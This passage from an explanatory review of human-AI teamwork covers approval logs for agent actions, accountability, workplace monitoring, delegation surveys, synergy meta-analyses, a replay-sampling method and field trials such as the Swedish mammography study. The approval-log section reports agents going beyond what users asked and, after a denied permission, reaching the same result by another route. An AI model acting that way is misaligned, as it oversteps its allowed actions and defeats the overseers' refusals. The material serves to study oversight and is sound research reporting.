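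The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most permission prompts with the classifier. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and the company warned against using it in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

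Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can be good supervision if they can undo the damage, but it is too late once the agent has deleted a database or posted a letter.

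Developers who carefully review the code that AI agents write may still approve the agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70 against 43 per cent). This may be because of how they use agents, though adjusting for how often and how long they had used them barely changed the result. Developers who gave agents more independence reported scrutinising actions less. The developers reported their own habits, so the true figures could be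 higher or lower.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) observed which actions people outside the software industry approved. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks.

| How participants gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
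|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model passed some actions and referred the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Set rules in advance for each kind of action | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Participants in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

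Participants may have wanted some of the actions they approved. When the assistant needed approval for every action, 30 of 34 participants let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan also recruited some people only for the rule-setting group, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. The assistant touched no real accounts, so participants risked none of their own money or messages.

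### When an approval is evidence of a check

An approval in the log is evidence that an action was safe only if the person would have been less likely to approve a dangerous one. Suppose that 1 command in 100 is dangerous, and that people approve 97 per cent of safe commands and 86 per cent of dangerous ones, roughly as in Anthropic's figures. Then 0.9 per cent of approved commands are still dangerous, so the approval step has removed very little of the risk. If people caught 90 per cent of dangerous commands, only 0.1 per cent of approved ones would be dangerous.

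The bank could measure how often its officers catch errors by occasionally planting a wrong income in a draft and making sure the letter is never sent. If an officer returned 45 of 50 such drafts, her signature on other drafts would be good evidence that she had checked them. The result would apply only to the kind of error the bank had planted and to similar working conditions. Anthropic's testers did much worse later in a session, so the bank could learn little about the officer's signatures at five in the afternoon from a test at nine in the morning.

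The log also has to record what the person saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. A logged approval of such a prompt shows that someone saw the command but doesn't show whether they understood its effects.

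Designers also need to choose what to show people, rather than showing them everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can undo the action, and that records of what an agent has done should highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources it used. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to let through several kinds of risky action. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to look at.

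Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed but only 3 per cent of single permission requests. Approval of a plan may therefore be better evidence that a person thought about the decision than approval of a single request, although people also reject plans because they have changed their minds about what they want. Logs can record a click on one action, a standing permission and a classifier's decision all as "approved". They should distinguish the three, because only a click on that action could show that a person considered it.

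Refusals need a similar check. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents often look for another way to act after a user denies permission. If the officer refuses to let the agent email an applicant, but the agent sends the same message through the bank's app, the log will contain a refusal that had little effect.

### Answering for accuracy, process and results

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. Students carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was usually right. They could make an omission error by missing a problem that the aid failed to flag, or a commission error by following a wrong instruction even though other instruments contradicted it. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions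 made fewer of these errors. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not reduce errors in the same way.

What the bank measures may therefore matter as much as whether it measures anything. An officer has a strong reason to open the payslips if she has to explain a wrong income, but little reason if she has to explain how few letters she cleared.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), an earlier experiment with professional pilots, found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance did not reduce their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

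Researchers also disagree about whether people should answer for how they decide or for how things turn out. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed and interested in accuracy and in how people reached their decisions. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who learn of the audience only after deciding tend to defend what they have done.

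Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) reached a different result in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their results were more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The latter group was better at passing on what they knew.

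Unlike forecasters, who eventually learn whether they were right, a bank never learns whether it was right to refuse a loan, so it has to ask its officers how they reached their decisions. It can still hold them to account for errors it can verify, such as a wrong income figure. These experiments all predate today's language models, which might give an officer fluent reasons to repeat as a justification.

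### What recording costs the people recorded

The bank needs a record of an officer's work to ask her how she decided, and being recorded may affect her. *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pools studies of monitored and unmonitored workers and reports average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

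| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately slow work | 0.09 |

The effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress. But the pooled studies show no sign that monitored workers performed better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) also found more stress and no evidence of better performance. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

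These studies mostly measure ordinary output rather than whether people catch a machine's mistakes, so an officer might still open the payslips more often if the bank recorded whether she did. She might also open and close them without reading, which would make the record look better without making the decision more accurate. On this evidence, the bank would do best to log only a few facts about each letter and tell staff what it records.

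### What people want to delegate

An organisation can't ask people to check everything, so it has to choose where they keep authority. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

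| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none | Wanted AI to do all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10% | 21% |
| Communication | 2.37 | not given | 25% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 19% | 17% |
| Work | 1.96 | not given | 11% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | not given | 10% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 32% | 10% |

People's average willingness to delegate in finance was middling, but they were divided, with almost as many wanting to hand over everything as nothing. Across all areas, people chose full delegation in 15 per cent of answers. On a five-point scale, they trusted an AI agent working alone (3.02) less than a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43). Trust in the AI was strongly associated with wanting it to do more, but concern about privacy was not, once Wheeler and colleagues had adjusted for other factors.

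In written answers, many participants said they wanted the AI to do most of a task and leave the important choices to them. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. But participants explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8 per cent of the answers. Others may have taken this for granted, because the question was about how the AI should perform the task, not who should make the final decision.

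People may want the final say over an AI system's actions without using it well. In Yan's experiment, the participants who set rules mostly asked for a say over spending, messages, deletions and private data, and then approved most of the unrequested actions put to them. Only observation can show how people use their authority when they are busy and reviewing many similar requests, though surveys can show where they want it.

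Wheeler and colleagues also asked people about handing over their own tasks, but the bank decides how much of a loan applicant's case an agent handles. Someone who would happily let an agent book a flight might still want a person to read her payslips before refusing her a loan.

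## Studies comparing joint work with the human alone and the machine alone

A bank that compares joint work only with its officers' work alone may keep a workflow that performs worse than the machine alone. In the earlier loan example, officers got 70 of 100 applications right alone and 78 with the model, but the model alone got 82. Comparing joint work only with the machine's can also mislead. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe an experiment in which people edited summaries drafted by an AI system. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7 and the AI's own scored 4.7, but summaries people wrote without AI scored 5.8.

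### Hedges' g

Experiments report accuracy, error, quality ratings or minutes, so anyone pooling them needs a common scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much participants differ from one another. A small correction offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences:

g = (joint average − baseline average) / standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)),

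where N is the total number of participants.

Suppose 20 officers work alone and 20 others work with the model, and the standard deviation is 10 correct decisions. The gain over the officers working alone is 8 / 10, or 0.8, and the correction lowers it to 0.78. Comparing the joint result with the model's 82 gives a g of −0.39, using the same standard deviation and correction for simplicity. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

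If the officers were more alike, with a standard deviation of 5, the same eight extra correct decisions would give a g of 1.57. A bank therefore can't work out from g alone how many errors it would avoid.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. These gave 370 comparisons, mostly with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. On average, joint work was better than the person alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (effect size −0.23). The table shows how the second figure varied.

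| Comparisons | Number | g against the better party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decisions between options, or numerical estimates | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Open-ended content, such as text | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Machine explained its output | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
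| Machine gave no explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| Fixed division of labour | 4 | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

The largest difference was between cases where the person was stronger and cases where the machine was. This difference appeared in one set of experiments that used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI system that was 73 per cent accurate on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. However, the theory of reliance patterns shows that people who seldom change their minds would produce a similar split.

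In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, too few to support a general rule. In one, physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on specific features of a patient's movements, and the system made the assessment. Together they were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the therapists alone and 87 per cent for the system alone. In another, a model classified the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than a person, and people classified the rest. Joint accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the model alone. In the third, the summary-editing experiment, joint work did worse than the person alone.

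Explanations made no significant difference on average, but this may reflect how researchers tested them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same data and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition that told participants whether their answers were right. When participants had explanations without this feedback, g was −0.31, compared with 0.30 when they had both, although the interval for the second estimate ran from −0.18 to 0.48. People who never learn whether they were right have little chance to discover which explanations to distrust. But no experiment in the set randomly varied feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

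### The 2026 update on generative AI

In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents search for new experiments on generative AI, read them and add their results to the analysis. From 15,495 records, the agents selected 420 papers containing 1,955 comparisons. Joint work beat the person alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, joint work did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Hardly any of the papers had appeared in the 2024 analysis, so the earlier pattern was repeated in new evidence and with a different kind of AI.

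Division of labour was associated with larger gains over the person alone (p = 0.005) and with better results relative to the better of the person or machine alone (p = 0.031). Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone (p = 0.002), but the paper reports no matching improvement in synergy. This could happen if explanations mainly persuade people to follow a machine that performs better than they do.

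These findings are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. By chance, about one test in 32 would produce a p-value of 0.031 or lower. Researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that split easily. Based on this evidence, an organisation could reasonably try dividing the work, but it should measure the result.

The synergy estimate has a selection problem as well. Of 451 experiments that compared joint work with the person, 54 also tested the AI alone. Researchers probably do this most often when the AI can finish the task by itself, which leaves out tasks where people might add more. Removing eight outliers also shrinks the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remains significant. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments showed larger gains over the person, so the estimates of 0.64 and 0.53 may be too high.

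Mistakes by the AI agents could affect any of these figures. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each stage. A second agent, running on another company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions to include a paper. It found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers, but a sample that small cannot rule out errors in up to about one paper in ten.

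*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, and because review takes time, many of its experiments tested models that organisations have since replaced. Two 2026 studies outside this pool compared people and AI on identical questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5-mini answer separately, then used confidence-based rules to choose between their answers. The AI alone was right on 68.9 per cent of the test questions, the majority of the human raters on 49.9 per cent, and the combination on 69.3 per cent. People hadn't seen the AI's answers, so misplaced trust can't explain the small gain. On only 8.9 per cent of questions were people right and the AI wrong, and the rules could not reliably identify those questions.

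*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* used 3,957 questions on which people and Anthropic's Sonnet scored closer together, at 62.5 and 65.3 per cent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0 per cent. Across 260 combinations of data and method, the best available rule averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two.

### What the average does not imply for one workplace

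A particular team can do better than its better member even though the average effect is negative. In both meta-analyses, over 90 per cent of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error. In the 2024 model, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects on synergy was about 1.1, almost five times the size of the average. Joint work beat the better member in 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks.

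In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a language model, which had recommendations from a conventional optimisation program. They scored 0.534 on average. The study also tested people using the program without the language model, and the language model using the program without people. The better of these two scored 0.484, so the full team did about 10 per cent better.

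Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If the scoring model makes 18 errors in 100 decisions, but two of them would cost the bank more than all the others combined, officers who catch those two might be worth keeping even if the team makes 22 errors. Neither meta-analysis can show whether a bank needs someone to be accountable for a refusal, or whether its officers would lose their skill if the model took over.

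### Testing a workflow with selective replays

An organisation that already runs a joint workflow sees only the joint result. To find out what either party would have done alone, it has to replay the task, and an officer's time is expensive. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, propose a method called TEAM-DESIGN for deciding which tasks to replay and for judging the workflow from the results. At the bank it would work like this:

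1. On a small pilot set of files, the bank runs the officer alone, the model alone and the two together. It uses the results to predict how each party would do alone on other kinds of file.
2. For every file in the main evaluation, it sets one probability of replaying it with an officer alone and another of replaying it with the model alone.
3. It draws the replays at random and records the probabilities.
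4. It estimates the workflow's gain over each party, using predictions for all files and corrections from the replayed ones.
5. It keeps the workflow only if the lower 95 per cent confidence bounds on both gains are above zero, or above whatever minimum gain it has set.

The estimate in step 4 averages a score for each file:

score = T − m − (R / q) × (Y − m).

Here T is 1 if the joint decision was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the predicted result for the officer alone, and Y is her actual result in a replay. R is 1 if the bank replayed the file and 0 if it didn't, and q is the probability of a replay.

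With m = 0.7 and q = 0.2, the bank replays on average one of every five similar files on which the joint decision was right. The correction from that file therefore counts five times (1 / 0.2), once for that file and once for each of the other four.

| What the officer alone would have done | Score of each file not replayed | Score of the replayed file | Average of the five | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
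| Right on all five | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong on all five | 0.3 | 3.8 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction of 0.7 was wrong in both rows, yet the average matches the true gain. In a real sample, the number of replays varies by chance, and poor predictions make the estimate noisier without biasing it. The estimate stays unbiased only if the bank draws the replays at random, because officers who chose which files to redo might pick the easy ones.

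The probability of replaying a file rises with the square root of how unpredictable the result is and falls with the square root of the cost, so a file that costs four times as much to replay is half as likely to be replayed, other things being equal. The method also spends more of the budget on whichever comparison is harder to settle, because the workflow has to pass both.

Confirming a small gain takes many files. Suppose that the joint decision is right and the officer's own wrong, or the reverse, on 30 per cent of files, that the comparison with the model is no harder, and that the bank replays every file. Khosravi and Huo's formula then gives about 1,600 files for an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true gain of four percentage points, and about 400 for a gain of eight points.

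At the loan desk, the log already contains the scoring model's recommendation, so getting the machine-alone result takes almost no extra work. To get the officer-alone result, the bank would need someone who hadn't seen the draft. The bank would also need to know the right answer, so it could use this test for verifiable errors, such as a wrong income, but not for the refusals themselves.

### Six clinical settings and a coding benchmark

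Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed two medical studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. They scored each stated probability p as 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient had the condition and 0 otherwise. A clinician who states a probability of 80 per cent for a patient with the condition scores 0.96.

| Setting | Judgements | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over AI alone |
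|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | 0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | 0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | 0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | 0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI advice | 1,508 | 0.0836 | −0.0206 |
| Melanoma, AI advice with explanations | 1,508 | 0.0713 | −0.0328 |

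Clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone in all six settings, but never better than the AI alone. In two of the X-ray settings, the gain over clinicians alone could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so an earlier viewing may have affected a later judgement. Three of the seven clinical data sets in the theory of reliance patterns showed synergy, so these six settings from two studies do not show that joint work fails in medicine generally.

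The coding benchmark had the opposite result. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave each of 45 computer science students and recent graduates two programming tasks to do alone and two to do with a coding agent. The participants solved 17 of 90 tasks alone (18.89 per cent) and 28 of 90 with the agent (31.11 per cent). The agent alone solved 0.67 per cent.

People working with the agent were almost certain to beat the agent alone, because the benchmark accepted a type of task only if the leading models nearly always failed it. The comparison with people working alone is more informative, but the tasks also included tedious parts meant to make working without AI slow, and participants had an hour for each task. The results show that people and agents can solve more together on tasks built to need both, but they give little evidence of how common such tasks are. The models date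 from July 2025. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, whether a task needs a person depends on the model, so a newer agent might solve some of these alone.

### When simpler sampling does better

Khosravi and Huo tested TEAM-DESIGN mainly on simulated tasks, where they knew the true gains. They compared it with Neyman allocation, an older method that concentrates replays where results are uncertain and take few resources to obtain. Neyman allocation ignores how close each comparison is to failing. The first three rows show how often each method correctly concluded that the workflow beat both the human alone and the machine alone.

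| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison clearly harder | 77.1% | 65.1% |
| One replay costs five times as much as the other | 57.9% | 54.1% |
| Both comparisons similarly hard | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Workflow only equals one party (false approvals) | 3.6% | 4.6% |

TEAM-DESIGN does worse when the two comparisons are similarly hard, because there is no imbalance to exploit and noise in the pilot can lead it to assign extra replays to the wrong one. The main simulations also don't count the pilot's replays toward the budget. The pilot's 500 tasks need 1,000 replays, almost as many as the 1,200 in the evaluation that follows. In a simpler simulation that did count them, the method still beat an even split when one comparison was much harder.

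In a test that kept the structure of the X-ray data but shifted the average results, TEAM-DESIGN estimated the harder gain more precisely than Neyman allocation. With a fifth of the possible replays, its typical error was 0.0104, compared with 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. But the gain was only 0.01, so even the better estimate was too rough to settle the decision. When the simulated evaluation had 1,000 tasks instead of 3,000, TEAM-DESIGN reached the right conclusion in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent when every task had the same chance of a replay. A small lender would probably lose little by choosing this simpler method.

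## Field experiments and trials on how to organise the team

Replaying a sample of files can show whether a bank's present workflow beats the officer and the model. To test whether a different workflow would do better, researchers randomly assign people or cases to different arrangements. Four such studies varied who was on the team, who did which part of the work, or who decided how much human attention each case received.

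### Who is on the team

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day developing a proposal, such as a new product or package, for a real problem in their own business unit. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and some in each group had an AI system built on GPT-4. Every pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side, as the company's early-stage teams do. Experts who did not know how each proposal had been produced scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

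| Arrangement | Proposals | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, using half the staff time. Pairs gained less from AI than individuals did. The difference between pairs with and without AI was about 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI produced the most top-rated proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI was not statistically significant either.

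In the same experiment, each person or pair wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas, but people who used it were worse at choosing among them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 37 per cent for people with AI and 20 per cent expected by chance. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because the whole set was better. The researchers suggest that people with AI chose less well because AI tends to agree with its user where a colleague might object, but they did not test this, and participants may not have asked the AI for help with the choice.

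AI also supplied some of the expertise that a colleague would have brought. Researchers working alone without AI tended towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards marketing ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Among employees who seldom worked on new products, pairs without AI scored only 0.02 higher than individuals without AI, while individuals with AI scored 0.32 higher.

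The study had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can show augmentation but not synergy. This matters because, for many participants, more than three-quarters of the final text came from the AI's output. The experiment ran from May to July 2024, with models that are now more than two years old. A current model might write better ideas or choose better among them, and either would change the comparison. The pairs were also mostly strangers who worked together for one day.

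Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, found that adding a better player can reduce a team's performance. Pairs of people played a video game in which they had one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some pairs with the game's built-in AI player. Kogut told Harvard Business Review (2024) that, playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4, and that only 3 per cent of people outperformed it. Yet in the first round after the change, pairs with an AI member collected 8 per cent fewer ingredients than pairs that stayed together. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone in the sixth.

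Players with an AI partner were worse at anticipating one another's movements and collided more often, according to Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches. Teams of low and medium skill did worse with the AI, while the best players' teams did slightly better. Two pairs shared each screen, and when an AI replaced a player in one pair, the all-human pair also did worse. In surveys, 84 per cent of respondents preferred a human teammate, even though the whole team earned bonuses for playing well.

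Some of the initial loss may come from losing a familiar partner. An earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* mentions that the experiment also introduced new human players, and Kogut said that only the AI player disrupted the neighbouring team as well. The loss was brief, but even in the last round the teams with AI only caught up with those without it, so a partner that was 17 per cent better alone had not yet made the team any better.

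Replacing a human colleague with an AI system did no such harm at Procter & Gamble, perhaps because staff there could decide when to consult the AI and what to keep of its output. In the game, partners move at the same time and have to guess what the other will do next. A loan officer reading a finished draft is in much the same position as the Procter & Gamble staff, so the coordination losses in the game are probably a poor guide to her work. They may be a better guide to settings where people and machines act at the same time, such as a warehouse floor.

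What an organisation calls the AI may also affect how people work with it. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by the consultancy BCG in which three groups received the same document. One group believed it came from a human employee, another from an AI tool, and the third from an AI "employee" with a name. People in the third group found fewer errors, felt less accountable for mistakes, and were more likely to ask another employee to review the work. So if the bank gave its drafting agent a name and a place on the organisation chart, officers might check its letters less carefully. An auditor would want the log to record how the screen had described the author.

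### Who does which part

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could divide the work as they liked. The researchers recruited 2,234 Americans online and paired each with either another person or an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a chat window and a page where both could write text and choose or generate images. The agent could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement. Participants were not told what kind of partner they had until afterwards, but about 95 per cent of those paired with the agent guessed correctly.

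The teams made 11,024 advertisements, and a separate group of people rated them on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | People paired with an agent, compared with people paired with a person |
|---|---|
| Advertisements submitted per person | 50% more |
| Rated quality of text | 0.32 points higher |
| Rated quality of images | 0.14 points lower |
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
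| Share of text written by the partner | 58%, against 50% |
| Variety of the text | lower |

The productivity figure depends on counting output per person. Based on the totals, someone with an agent submitted about 5.8 advertisements and someone with a human partner about 3.9, so a human pair submitted about 7.7. A firm with two employees would get more advertisements by giving each an agent (11.6) than by pairing them with each other. But no one in the experiment worked alone. A person who didn't have to agree every submission with a partner might have been faster even without an agent, so the 50 per cent could partly reflect human partners slowing each other down. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they cannot separate this from the effect of the agent.

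Dropouts may bias the comparison in the other direction, in favour of the human pairs. Ju and Aral excluded 83 human pairs in which one member did not finish, whereas an employer would have to bear the loss of a missing colleague.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where they received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team performed about equally. Advertisements made with an agent had a click rate about 1 per cent lower, with a margin of error of roughly 5 per cent. Better-rated text was associated with more clicks and longer reading, and Ju and Aral calculate that the agent teams' better text raised their click rate by about 1 per cent. They argue that a zero overall effect can hide a real gain in one part of the work. However, this gain is small, and the evidence for it is correlational because text quality was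 not randomly assigned.

People who left more of the writing to the agent produced text that was rated higher, but their advertisements resembled one another more, which is a drawback for a firm that wants a range of campaigns to choose from. At Procter & Gamble, the gap in quality between the best and worst of a participant's five ideas was the same with AI as without it. The two findings are compatible because ideas can be worded alike and still differ in quality.

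Among people who worked with an agent, those who sent mostly instructions, plans and suggestions produced better-rated text and images than those who sent more social messages. In human pairs, social messages were associated with higher output. Participants chose their own messaging style, so more capable people may simply have written more instructions.

Ju and Aral advise organisations to assign text to agents and the choice of images to people. This advice follows from the ratings, but the experiment did not require any team to divide the work that way. Support for a fixed division of labour comes mainly from the pooled experiments on joint work, where it was associated with better results in exploratory tests.

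### Who routes the work

A third choice is how much human attention to give each case. In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI system could decide which scans need the second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. The system scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on scans that scored 8 or more they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas.

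Results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group show why one might route scans in this way.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The full trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to two radiologists without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the numbers of cancers found and readings needed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed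 before the next round or within two years of the last round.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
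| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings. Its interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not show that the new procedure reduces interval cancers, but any increase is probably smaller than the 20 per cent limit the researchers had set in advance.

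Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers barely fall. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, against 93 in the other group). Many of the other 65 may be tumours that the next screening round would have caught at a later stage, and some may be tumours that would never have caused harm and were treated needlessly. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and that there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of early tumour, which is reassuring. Results from later screening rounds would help to show how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

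The trial tested the routing, the visible scores and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reviews trials that gave AI other roles. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the detection rate was 4 per cent higher (interval 0 to 9 per cent). In the Korean AI-STREAM trial, a single radiologist read each scan with AI support, and detection rose by 13.8 per cent. The review advises against averaging these results with the Swedish ones because the trials addressed different questions. For a hospital choosing a workflow, the most relevant trial is therefore the one whose arrangement matches its own.

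### Tracing a single scan

The Swedish procedure is unusually easy to trace, because a fixed rule connects the machine's output to what happens next. For any one scan, an auditor with access to the hospital's records could in principle follow these steps:

1. The software gives the scan a risk score, or fails to. Software failures affected 342 scans, which then went to standard double reading.
2. The score places the scan on the list for one reader or the list for two.
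3. The first radiologist assesses it. On the list for two, a second radiologist then assesses it too, with the first opinion in view.
4. Either radiologist may refer a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decide together.
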